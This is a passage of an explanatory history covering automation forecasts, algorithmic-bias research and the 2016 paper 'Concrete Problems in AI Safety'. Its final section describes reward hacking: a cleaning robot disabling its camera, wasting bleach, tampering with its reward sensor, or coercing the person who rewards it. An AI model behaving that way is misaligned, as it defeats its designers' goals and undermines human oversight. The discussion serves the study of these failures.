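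The MIT economist David Autor made the sceptical case at TED in 2016. Autor (2017), in *Will automation take away all our jobs?*, observed that the United States had about twice as many bank tellers as in 1970, despite cash machines. The machines cut the number of tellers per branch by about a third, but they also made branches cheaper to open, and the number of branches rose by about 40 per cent. Two-thirds as many tellers per branch in 1.4 times as many branches would mean about 7 per cent fewer tellers overall. Cheaper branches may have offset most of the loss, but the growth in teller jobs must have come from something else.

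Autor's more general argument, which he called the O-ring principle, uses the economist Michael Kremer's model of work as a chain of steps, all of which must succeed. The name refers to the cheap rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a job has five steps, and training raises a worker's reliability on one of them from 90 to 99 per cent. If the other four each work 80 per cent of the time, the training raises the chance of overall success by about 4 percentage points. If machines bring the other four up to 99 per cent, the same training adds nearly 9 points. Automating part of a job can therefore make the rest more valuable. This holds only if people still do at least one step better than machines, and Ford would reply that learning machines may take over that step as well.

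Autor also argued that people never stop wanting new things, so new industries replace old ones. He thought forecasters of mass unemployment were arrogant to assume that no work would exist beyond what they could imagine. An Iowa farmer in 1900 could not have foreseen app developers. But Autor warned that middle-wage jobs in factories and offices were disappearing because their work follows rules that software can carry out, and that job growth was concentrated in high-paid professional work and low-paid service work.

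### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 per cent

The best-known number in the debate came from two Oxford researchers. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation. They got there in five steps:

1. They took 702 occupations from O*NET, a US government database that describes what each occupation requires.
2. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 of these by hand. An occupation got a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about.
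3. They chose nine O*NET measures of abilities and conditions that machines found difficult, such as finger dexterity, originality, persuasion and work in cramped spaces.
4. A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, learned from the 70 labels how the nine measures relate to automation. It then gave all 702 occupations a probability.
5. They added up the jobs in every occupation with a probability above 0.7.

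The classifier gives each occupation a score f, which can be any number, and converts it into a probability:

P(automatable) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−f))

A score of 0 means a probability of 50 per cent, and a score of about 0.85 reaches the 70 per cent cut-off. Frey and Osborne tested the method by training the classifier on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, using a hundred random splits. Given one occupation that the experts had called automatable and one they had not, the classifier ranked the automatable one higher about 89 per cent of the time.

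This test shows that the experts' labels were consistent with the nine measures, but not that the labels were right. If the experts were wrong about what would be difficult for machines, the classifier would repeat the mistake across all 702 occupations. The test also used only the occupations that the experts found easiest to judge.

The number of jobs classed as high risk also depends on the cut-off. Suppose three occupations employ 100 people each and have probabilities of 0.95, 0.72 and 0.68. With a cut-off of 0.7, 200 jobs are at high risk. The total falls to 100 with a cut-off of 0.75 and rises to 300 with a cut-off of 0.65.

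Frey and Osborne found that most drivers, office staff, factory workers, cashiers and telemarketers were at high risk of automation, while managers, teachers, doctors, artists and scientists were mostly at low risk. Frey and Osborne thought the main obstacle to automating creative work was stating human creative values clearly enough to encode them in a program. Bostrom similarly assumed, when he described value loading (giving an AI its values), that the obstacle was defining happiness clearly enough to program it. Systems that learn from examples have made both obstacles smaller.

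### From "at risk" to "will disappear"

Frey and Osborne called the high-risk jobs "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They did not try to estimate how many jobs machines would actually take, because that depends on wages, regulation and public acceptance. They were less cautious elsewhere in the paper, where they wrote that high-probability occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon", which partly excuses readers who missed these qualifications.

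People dropped the qualifications from Frey and Osborne's claim as they repeated it. Even critics left out the "perhaps" when they summarised it as covering jobs that computers could perform "within the next 10 to 20 years". A press article that the Center for Jobs reposted said machines could do "fully 47%" of jobs, presenting a probability above 0.7 as a certainty.

Popular accounts of Ford's book dropped the word "could" as well. According to KQED's *Futurist Martin Ford on the Threat of a Jobless Future* (2017), Ford argued that good jobs in law, healthcare and software design "will disappear". Frey and Osborne had put lawyers and most healthcare occupations in the low-risk group. A listener who connected Ford's warning with the 47 per cent figure would have misunderstood which jobs it covered and how certain it was.

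### Why another method gave 9 per cent

In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) used the same 70 per cent cut-off as Frey and Osborne but found only 9 per cent of American jobs at high risk. They objected that machines take over tasks, not whole occupations, and that people with the same job title often do different things. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98 per cent chance of automation, but only 24 per cent of these clerks do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. They put retail salespeople at 92 per cent, though only 4 per cent of them work without either.

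Arntz and colleagues matched Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities to individual American workers in an international survey that asks people what they do at work. The survey records only broad groups of occupations, so each worker had several possible probabilities. A statistical procedure repeatedly gave more weight to those that best fitted the worker's tasks, education and other characteristics. The model then predicted a probability for every worker in the survey across 21 countries. The share of workers with a probability above 70 per cent ranged from 6 per cent in South Korea to 12 per cent in Austria. The new method put 12 per cent of German jobs at risk, while an earlier study that applied the American probabilities directly to German occupations had put 59 per cent at risk.

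Most of the gap comes from jobs that moved from above the high-risk cut-off into the middle of the range. Suppose Frey and Osborne's method gives ten clerks a probability of 0.98 each, so all ten are at high risk. If a closer look at their tasks lowers eight of them to 0.65, the number at high risk falls from ten to two, but the average probability falls only from 0.98 to about 0.72.

The share of jobs counted as at high risk of automation depends heavily on the cut-off. A later OECD study of 32 countries estimated that 14 per cent of jobs had a more than 70 per cent chance of being automated, and another 32 per cent had a 50 to 70 per cent chance. With a cut-off of 50 per cent, its headline figure would have been 46 per cent, almost the same as Frey and Osborne's.

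Arntz and colleagues were right that occupations are too coarse a unit, but they built their estimate of 9 per cent from the same expert labels as Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent, so it is not an independent check. Some of the drop may also be statistical, because when survey answers only partly explain the probabilities, a model's predictions bunch towards the middle and fewer of them pass a high cut-off. Face-to-face contact also doesn't always protect a job, since many shoppers are happy to buy online without meeting a salesperson.

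The new figure was also simplified. The World Economic Forum's *A robot is coming for your job?* (2016) presented it to general readers as the share of jobs that "are automatable", although Arntz and colleagues had warned against reading it as a forecast of job losses. Companies adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and new technology also creates jobs.

### Why jobs stayed outside technical safety

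The books on jobs reached AI safety early, through well-placed people. Brynjolfsson, Osborne and Manyika gave feedback on the 2015 priorities document. In it, Russell and colleagues asked which jobs machines would take and how whole populations fare when they do not need to work, mentioning the aristocrats of antiquity and the citizens of Qatar. Bostrom's institute hosted Frey and Osborne's paper on its website. In slides from January 2017, which the Future of Life Institute put online, Brynjolfsson warned that "there is no economic law that everyone, or even most people, will benefit" (Brynjolfsson, 2017). Even so, research on jobs received only about 2 per cent of the Future of Life Institute's first grants.

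Part of the explanation may be that the two subjects need different skills. Labour economists work with surveys and employment records, while technical safety researchers train systems and prove theorems. But Osborne was a machine learning researcher, and *The Second Machine Age* included a problem for engineers. Brynjolfsson and McAfee listed proposals they had heard, including prizes and other incentives to steer invention towards machines that augment people. A researcher could have turned that into a test, for example by scoring a system on how much it improves a person's work rather than on how well it performs alone. Russell's assistance games came close, since the machine's purpose is to help a person, but success in them depends on whether that person gets what they want, not on whether anyone keeps a job.

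Funding also separated research on automation and jobs from technical AI safety. The OECD commissioned the study by Arntz and colleagues, and economists already had university posts and journals. Project Syndicate's *Intelligent Machines and Displaced Workers* (2014) shows how quickly the fears in *The Second Machine Age* entered ordinary debate about economic policy. Technical safety depended on a few donors who worried about human extinction. But different funders cannot be the whole explanation, because the Future of Life Institute invited proposals on economics. The total for economics may have been small because few economists applied or because reviewers preferred other projects.

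Safety researchers probably paid little attention to jobs because the subject did not look neglected. Open Philanthropy looked for important problems that other donors were ignoring, and unemployment was plainly not one of them. Autor lists alarms about it from the Luddites, from an American secretary of labour in the 1920s and from the economist Wassily Leontief in 1982, and by 2016 an established discipline was studying it. This was a sound reason for leaving employment forecasts to labour economists, but a weaker one for also leaving them the design of machines that augment people, which they were not equipped to take on.

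### The windfall clause

One economic idea did enter AI safety research, but it came from *Superintelligence*, not from the books on jobs. Bostrom suggested that a company could adopt a "windfall clause", an advance promise to share any profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year, with all of humanity. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Bostrom's institute, developed the idea into a detailed proposal in *The Windfall Clause* (2020).

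A promise to give away part of any extremely large future profit is attractive because it costs a company little when made. Suppose a company agrees to give away 20 per cent of any annual profit above $1 trillion. If it earned $1.5 trillion in one year, it would owe $100 billion. If the chance of such a year is one in a thousand, the promise costs it an average of $100 million, and it gains goodwill immediately. But the promise would be hard to enforce, because a company that rich would have both the motive and the means to escape the contract. OpenAI adopted a related idea in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and reserved the rest for its non-profit. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

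The windfall clause resembles a proposal that Brynjolfsson and McAfee had relayed, a national fund that would own shares and pay every citizen a dividend. Both address only income, whereas McAfee had quoted Voltaire's remark that work saves people from boredom and vice as well as need. The clause also belongs to law and policy, not technical safety. GovAI, the centre that developed it, later invited Autor to speak about work (*David Autor, Katya Klinova, Ioana Marinescu on the Work of the Future*), so by then the subject was part of AI governance.

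### The labour market in 2026

Language models have tested the forecasts harder than robots did, and the results so far are mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France (2026) reported in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

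The Canadian study also found that youth hiring had fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which shows why a comparison group is essential. If hiring fell by 20 per cent in exposed jobs and 15 per cent in the others, AI could explain at most about 5 of the 20 points, unless it had also affected the less exposed jobs. Even that gap might not be due to AI, since exposed industries such as software may have cut back for other reasons.

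Mass unemployment has not occurred. The American unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, as HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs since May 2023 that companies had attributed to AI, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That count excludes young people whom companies never hired, but even ten times as many would be far below the roughly 65 million jobs in Frey and Osborne's high-risk group, the 47 per cent that many readers took as a forecast of losses. Frey and Osborne had given a time frame of "perhaps a decade or two", which runs to 2033, and had not forecast job losses.

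Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations has held up less well. They considered mathematicians safe because the work requires originality, but AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics. They also expected automation to fall mainly on low-paid work. Goldman Sachs sees it weighing on jobs in customer service, as Frey and Osborne expected, but also in marketing, graphic design and parts of the technology industry. Ford was more accurate about professional work, but automation has not so far caused as much unemployment as he expected. Autor, like Arntz and colleagues, has been the most accurate about the total number of jobs. Brynjolfsson and McAfee were right to expect uneven effects, but they thought the right education would protect people, and some of the clearest signs of trouble are now among young people starting out in skilled occupations.

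## Weapons of Math Destruction and research on biased algorithms

The books on jobs were about machines that work well enough to replace people, but software can also do harm by working badly. *Weapons of Math Destruction* (O'Neil, 2016) described software that was already scoring teachers, job applicants, borrowers and prisoners, often with no way for them to appeal. None of its examples requires a machine more intelligent than a person. Cathy O'Neil had been a number theorist at Barnard College and then an analyst at a hedge fund during the crash of 2008. She later became a data scientist and joined a banking reform group that came out of Occupy Wall Street.

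### How a formula cost a teacher her job

In 2009 the school district of Washington, D.C. began scoring its teachers in order to dismiss the worst. Half of fifth-grade teacher Sarah Wysocki's score came from a value-added model, a formula that compares pupils' test results with those from a year earlier, adjusts for factors such as poverty, and attributes the rest of the change to the teacher. Wysocki's principal and her pupils' parents praised her work, but her value-added score was so low that the district dismissed her in 2011, along with 205 others.

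O'Neil objected that a class of 25 or 30 pupils is far too small for such a calculation. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a pupil's yearly progress typically varies by 10 points for reasons unrelated to the teacher. The average for a class of 25 then varies by about 10 ÷ √25 = 2 points through luck. If the real differences between teachers are also about 2 points, luck accounts for half of the variance in their scores. Averaging four years of results would halve the effect of luck, but Wysocki had been at the school for only two years.

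The starting scores may also have been false. Many of Wysocki's pupils came from a school where 29 per cent had ranked as advanced readers, five times the district's average, yet she found that many of them struggled with simple sentences. Newspapers later reported suspicious numbers of erasures on the tests at 41 schools, including that one. Teachers there could lose their jobs over low scores and earn bonuses of up to $8,000 for high ones, so some had a motive to correct their pupils' answers. If a teacher had added 10 points to the scores of ten pupils in a class of 25, the class would have started the next year with an average 4 points too high, and its new teacher would seem to have set it back. A district official called the erasures "suggestive" but said the evidence was inconclusive, and Wysocki's dismissal stood.

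If O'Neil's explanation is right, the earlier teachers acted much like the robot vacuum cleaner that empties its container so that it can clean up again. AI safety researchers would call this behavior reward hacking in a trained system.

The district also had no way to find out whether it had dismissed the right people. A bookshop can correct its recommendation program when bad recommendations reduce sales, but a district never sees how a dismissed teacher's next class would have done. Wysocki found a job within days at a school in an affluent part of Virginia.

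### Opacity, scale and damage

O'Neil called a model a weapon of math destruction if it was opaque to the people it scored, operated on a large scale or could grow to do so, and damaged people's lives.

O'Neil applied the test to the LSI–R, a questionnaire that at least 24 American states used to estimate whether a prisoner would offend again. It asks about earlier convictions, but also about the prisoner's first contact with the police and whether friends and relatives have criminal records. Prisoners do not learn how their answers produce the score, and judges in some states used it in sentencing. O'Neil thought that giving any weight to a prisoner's family or neighbourhood was unjust, because a court would not admit such facts as evidence. She objected to using these facts at all, so a more accurate questionnaire would not meet her objection.

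O'Neil also described a feedback loop. A high score leads to a longer sentence, which makes it harder to find work after release. That makes another offence more likely, which then seems to confirm the score. This is plausible, but she argued for it without measuring it. A researcher could test it by comparing prisoners who scored just above and just below the cutoff for longer sentences.

O'Neil's definition, with its three features, is loose. She set no threshold for any of them, and she included models that were still small and scores that some prisoners could see. Her name for such models was memorable, and readers could learn from it what to worry about, but a researcher could not use it to decide whether a given program qualified. Her separate complaints about small samples, false data and missing feedback were much more precise.

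### The talks

O'Neil (2017), in *The era of blind faith in big data must end*, gave TED's audience a shorter version with a practical proposal. She wanted auditors to examine an algorithm in four steps:

- Check the data, for instance whether arrests reflect who commits crimes or where the police look.
- Check the definition of success.
- Ask how often the algorithm is wrong, for whom, and what the errors cost.
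- Consider its long-term effects, including feedback loops.

The second step came from a thought experiment about Fox News, whose founder had left after more than 20 women complained of sexual harassment. In it, the company trains a hiring program on 21 years of applications and defines success as staying four years and earning a promotion. The program would reject women because few of them had succeeded by that definition. It would accurately reflect the company's past but wouldn't help the company change.

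In a talk that went online in 2016, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that intelligent machines fail "in ways that don't fit human error patterns", according to a summary in Wayne State University's *Most Influential Thought Leaders in Business*. For example, a hiring program might screen out people likely to become depressed, even though no one asked it to. In a second talk, *We're Building a Dystopia Just to Make People Click on Ads* (2017), she called robots running amok "a distant threat" and was more afraid of powerful people using AI to control and manipulate everyone else. Solving the control problem would not help with that, because the machines would be doing what their owners wanted.

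Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that face detection software did not register her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. In her talk *How I'm fighting bias in algorithms*, she recalled that a robot in Hong Kong had also failed to detect her face, because its makers had downloaded the same free software she had used as an undergraduate. She blamed training data with too few faces like hers. She also cited O'Neil's book and announced the Algorithmic Justice League, to which people could report biased software.

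By January 2020 O'Neil's talk had about 1.4 million views and Buolamwini's 1.2 million, much smaller audiences than Bostrom and Harris have had.

### Gender Shades

Buolamwini went on to measure the bias with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Their paper *Gender Shades* (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. Standard collections of test photographs were unsuitable because around 80 per cent or more of the people in them had lighter skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru gathered photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They labelled each photograph by gender and by skin type, using a scale that dermatologists use.

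| Program | Errors overall | Errors on darker-skinned women | Errors on lighter-skinned men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ (Megvii) | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

An average can hide differences this large. If nine tenths of a test set were lighter-skinned men and the rest darker-skinned women, the error rate of IBM's program would be below 4 per cent, but with equal numbers of each it would be 17.5 per cent. So a company that tested its product on the usual photographs could honestly report a good result.

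The problem also turned out to be fixable. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5 per cent and IBM's to 17 per cent. They also found large biases in Amazon's service using the same method.

Buolamwini's talk was somewhat imprecise in moving from software that could not find her face to police software that might identify the wrong suspect. Finding a face, guessing its gender and recognising whose it is are different tasks, and *Gender Shades* tested only gender guessing. Its error rates are evidence that face software can work much worse for some groups, but they do not show how likely the police are to arrest the wrong person.

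### Why one score cannot be fair in every way

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a program that scored Florida defendants on their risk of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 44.9 per cent of black people as higher risk, compared with 23.5 per cent of white people. Northpointe, the company behind the program, answered that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups, and both organisations' figures were roughly correct.

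The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Her result uses four quantities, each measured separately for every group:

- p, the base rate: the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value: of those whom the program labels high risk, the share who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate: of those who reoffend, the share whom the program had labelled low risk.
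- FPR, the false positive rate: of those who do not reoffend, the share whom the program had labelled high risk.

The fourth follows from the other three:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

The derivation starts with the share of the group that the program correctly labels high risk, which is p × (1−FNR). For each person in that share, there are (1−PPV)/PPV people mistakenly labeled high risk. Multiplying the two gives the mistaken labels as a share of the whole group, and dividing the result by 1−p gives them as a share of those who do not reoffend.

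Suppose that predictions of reoffending have a positive predictive value of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. Half of group A reoffend, compared with 30 per cent of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly labelled high risk | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 150 | 90 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
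| False positive rate | 150 ÷ 500 = 30% | 90 ÷ 700 = about 13% |

People labeled high-risk reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and the program misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely as those in group B to be labeled high-risk.

Making the false positive rates equal creates another inequality. If the designers raise group B's rate to 30 per cent and still miss 30 per cent of its reoffenders, they mislabel 210 people, and only half of the high-risk labels in group B are correct. If they lower group A's rate to 13 per cent and keep 70 per cent of its high-risk labels correct, the program identifies only 150 of the group's 500 reoffenders and misses 70 per cent, compared with 30 per cent in group B. The false positive rate, the false negative rate and the share of high-risk labels that are correct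 can all be equal across the groups only if the base rates are the same or the program is extremely good, for instance if it never gives a mistaken high-risk label.

The formula cannot determine which measure should be equal, because that depends on whether it is worse to detain someone harmless or to release someone dangerous, and on who is harmed. Nor does it justify every difference in error rates between groups, since a program's error rates may differ by more than the base rates require.

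It also takes the base rates as given, so O'Neil's first audit step applies here. She pointed out that black and white Americans smoke marijuana at the same rate, but that black people are four or five times as likely to be arrested for it. Programs such as COMPAS learn from new arrests or charges, not from crimes. Suppose 60 per cent of each group actually reoffend, and the police catch five sixths of the offenders in group A but half of those in group B. The recorded base rates are then 50 and 30 per cent, as in the example, although both groups reoffend at the same rate.

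O'Neil told her audience that auditors could question algorithms, "and they will tell us the truth every time". An auditor with the right data can compute each of these rates, but still has to decide which of them counts as fairness. O'Neil didn't mention that difficulty, although computer scientists had been publishing results of this kind since autumn 2016.

Research on bias therefore had problems as precise as those in the Berkeley papers on the off switch. The later proof that no single reward can satisfy all five criteria for corrigibility has a similar form, since it too shows that several reasonable demands conflict. One practical advantage of the work on fairness was that courts were already using the programs it described.

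### What the book started

Researchers were already studying biased algorithms before O'Neil's book came out in September 2016. Andrus and colleagues trace concern about biased data to the data mining community of the mid-2000s, and say that legal arguments about discrimination and ProPublica's investigation sped up the work. A workshop series on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning began in 2014 and grew into a conference established in 2017.

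Buolamwini's history fits this order. She writes in *Artificial intelligence has a problem with gender and racial bias* that she had her trouble with the mask in 2015, before O'Neil's book was published, so the book cannot have given her the problem. It gave her a way to connect faulty face software with loans, sentencing and hiring. O'Neil founded a company in 2017 to audit algorithms. Like *Life 3.0*, her book mainly brought existing research to the public, though O'Neil did less to set that research agenda than Tegmark did to set his.

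### The charge of distraction

In October 2016, Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and the law professor Ryan Calo argued in the *Nature* article *There is a blind spot in AI research* that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the dangers of systems already in use. They wanted researchers to study how such systems affect the people and communities around them. *The Devil You Don't Know*, Comment's review of O'Neil's book, made the same complaint about visions of a machine apocalypse. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested that superintelligence might be a distraction because the "wonderful stories" in Bostrom's and Tegmark's books make it easy to talk about, whether or not it is the greatest risk.

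The complaint grew louder in 2023, when a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* discusses this editorial.

The usual reply is that the two concerns do not compete. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that claims of distraction should generally be assumed false. Someone alarmed by Bostrom may also become more willing to hear about biased sentencing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, go further and count any research that aims to reduce harm from AI systems as AI safety, which would include *Gender Shades*. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe biased algorithms as a case of "social value misalignment". But counting both kinds of research as AI safety does not mean they are funded together, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede that safety researchers often treat bias as marginal to their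 field.

Work on extinction risk from AI could draw attention away from research on biased algorithms without reducing its funding. The two subjects can compete for newspaper coverage and researchers' time, which are both limited. But a donor who cares about human extinction might otherwise have given the money to work on pandemics, rather than to research on biased algorithms.

### Experiments with headlines

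Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect public concern in three online experiments run in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat. Others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants in the first experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the second rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter, and those in the third answered all three questions.

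The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings, compared with the control group. An asterisk marks a change that is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level after correcting for the large number of hypotheses.

| Rating | First experiment | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
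| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Immediate harm would matter (1 to 10) | | −0.42* | +0.11* |

Only the −0.42 estimate supports the claim that talk of existential risk distracts people from immediate harms, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.051). The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in that experiment also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. The paper's title is somewhat stronger than these mixed results justify. Emma Hoes was more careful when she told the University of Zurich that debate about distant dangers does not necessarily make people less alert to current ones.

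The ratings are a weak test of distraction because participants could rate both dangers highly, whereas editors and grant-makers have to choose what to cover or fund. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines in 2024, when biased AI was already a familiar subject. Fewer people had heard of it in 2016, so there was less concern for a story about superintelligence to displace. The results make it unlikely that reading about extinction simply displaces people's other worries, but they don't show where money or researchers went between 2014 and 2018.

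### Two groups of researchers

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped which AI safety and ethics researchers had written papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both. The map leaves out authors with a single paper.

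A co-authorship study found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within AI safety or within AI ethics, rather than between the two. The figure would have been about half if people who worked purely on safety or purely on ethics had chosen partners at random. Chains of at most five co-authorships connected 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random.

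Roytburg and Miller's evidence that contact between the two sides depends on a few people is also weaker than it looks. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the sides, but the figure was still 52.9 per cent with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration would appear in any network of the same shape. And 51 per cent of authors with two or more papers had matched keywords from both sides, which suggests that the two sides are less separate than the 83 per cent figure implies.

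The fact that two fields have separate co-authors is not evidence that one distracts from the other. Chemists and historians seldom write papers together, and neither group is short of money because of the other. The study also begins two years after the period in question, so it cannot show when the division began or whether popular books widened it. One field came from philosophy and decision theory and the other from data mining, law and the social sciences, so they might have stayed apart anyway.

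### Money and attention from 2014 to 2018

The grants are better evidence for those years. Most of the new money for AI safety came from Musk and Open Philanthropy, who gave it because they feared advanced AI. It isn't clear that much of it would otherwise have gone to research on bias. That research had other supporters, including the Ford Foundation, which is concerned with social justice. The foundation's *Fighting the “coded gaze”* (2018) promoted Buolamwini's work, and the foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League about $210,000 the following year.

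The charge is stronger when applied to a single grant programme. The Future of Life Institute had a fixed sum to award in 2015, and the list of priorities for its grants left out unfair scoring. People who worried mainly about superintelligence had helped to write that list. The list does not show whether researchers on bias applied and were rejected or never thought of applying.

The American government sided with Crawford and Calo. In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which discussed biased data in criminal justice and hiring at some length and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy".

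## Concrete Problems in AI Safety: the agenda rewritten for machine learning

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) restated the worry about machines with the wrong goals as five problems for people who train neural networks. This gave researchers a way to study dangerous AI with little mention of superintelligence, four months before the White House gave that subject a minor place in policy. Six researchers wrote the paper. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, while Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and John Schulman at OpenAI.

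"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" dealt with accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind but the system does something harmful and unexpected. It sorted accidents by cause. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, or the objective may be right but impractical to check often. The system may also do harm because it is still learning, or because its training did not cover the situation it is in.

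### One robot, five problems

A fictional office-cleaning robot illustrates all five problems. The last column of the table gives the nearest idea in Bostrom's book.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Nearest idea in *Superintelligence* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because the direct route is faster | Infrastructure profusion, as in the paperclip argument |
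| Reward hacking | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess | Perverse instantiation |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out someone's phone because it cannot ask about every object | Value learning, in part |
| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket | None |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory chemicals in an office | None, though the treacherous turn looks similar |

Roytburg and Miller also connect side effects with the paperclip example, and scalable oversight with the difficulty of supervising a superintelligence. But Bostrom and the 2016 paper each cover problems that the other doesn't. Bostrom's list of disastrous failures includes "mind crime", which *Malignant AI failure mode* defines as the mistreatment of computations that matter morally, and the 2016 paper has no equivalent.

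Side effects are the clearest example of what the restatement involved. Bostrom had mentioned, as an exception to his argument, a goal that penalises very wide effects on the world. Amodei and colleagues tried to work out how to write such a penalty. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a robot earns 10 points for moving a box by the direct route, which breaks a vase, and 9.9 for going around, so it takes the direct route. If the designer subtracts a point for every object that differs from its starting state, the robot goes around. But it also loses a point when an office worker moves a chair, so it has a reason to stop people from moving chairs.

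A better penalty compares the office with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. The robot still loses a point for the vase, but not for the chair, which would have moved anyway. However, "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is halfway through carrying something heavy. Another idea was to penalise the robot's influence over its surroundings, using a measure from information theory. That measure counts a button that cuts the power to a million homes as a single bit, because the robot can only press it or not. Amodei and colleagues credited earlier, informal work on "low impact" agents to Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute, who wrote about it in 2012, two years before the book.

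"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes several causes of reward hacking. A robot that can observe only part of the office can raise its score by observing less. A measure that normally goes with good work may stop doing so once the robot pursues it. Cleaning an office normally uses a lot of bleach, for example, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. A capable system might also tamper with the sensor or program that computes its reward. If a person gives the reward, the system has an incentive to coerce that person.

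Scalable oversight concerns tasks that take a long time to judge well. Someone might need a few hours to give the best possible judgement of how well an office has been cleaned. Training needs many thousands of judgements, so the designer falls back on a quick check, such as looking for visible dirt. Amodei and colleagues proposed an experiment in which a system is shown its reward in only 10 per cent of practice runs and has to learn almost as fast as one that is shown it every time.

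Researchers had already studied safe exploration a good deal. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but nobody can anticipate every disaster that a system running a power grid could cause.

Distributional shift also had a large literature. One standard remedy gives each training example a weight:

weight of example x = (how common x is in use) ÷ (how common x is in training)

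If factories make up 90 per cent of the training data and offices 10 per cent, and the robot will work in the opposite mix, reweighting gives each office example a weight of nine and each factory example a weight of one ninth. Reweighting cannot help if the training data contain no offices. The method also assumes that the right response to a given scene has not changed, which nobody can check without labelled examples from the new setting. Amodei and colleagues therefore wanted systems that could at least detect when their predictions were unreliable. They suggested testing this on speech recognisers, which made mistakes with accented or noisy speech and were usually overconfident about them.

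### What the restatement gained and lost

Amodei and colleagues cited *Superintelligence* as an example of the public discussion of extreme scenarios, then wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents". They thought such scenarios could lead to imprecise speculation, and cited critics who had noticed this, including Ernest Davis in his review of the book. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

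The main benefit was that a graduate student could start work on the problems immediately. Most come with a proposed experiment, such as a simulated room with a block to move and vases arranged differently each time. None depends on how fast AI will improve or whether one project will dominate the world. Amodei and colleagues also made a more modest case for the problems' importance than Bostrom had. They expected accidents to become more serious as reinforcement learning spread and as systems began to control machinery instead of just advising people.

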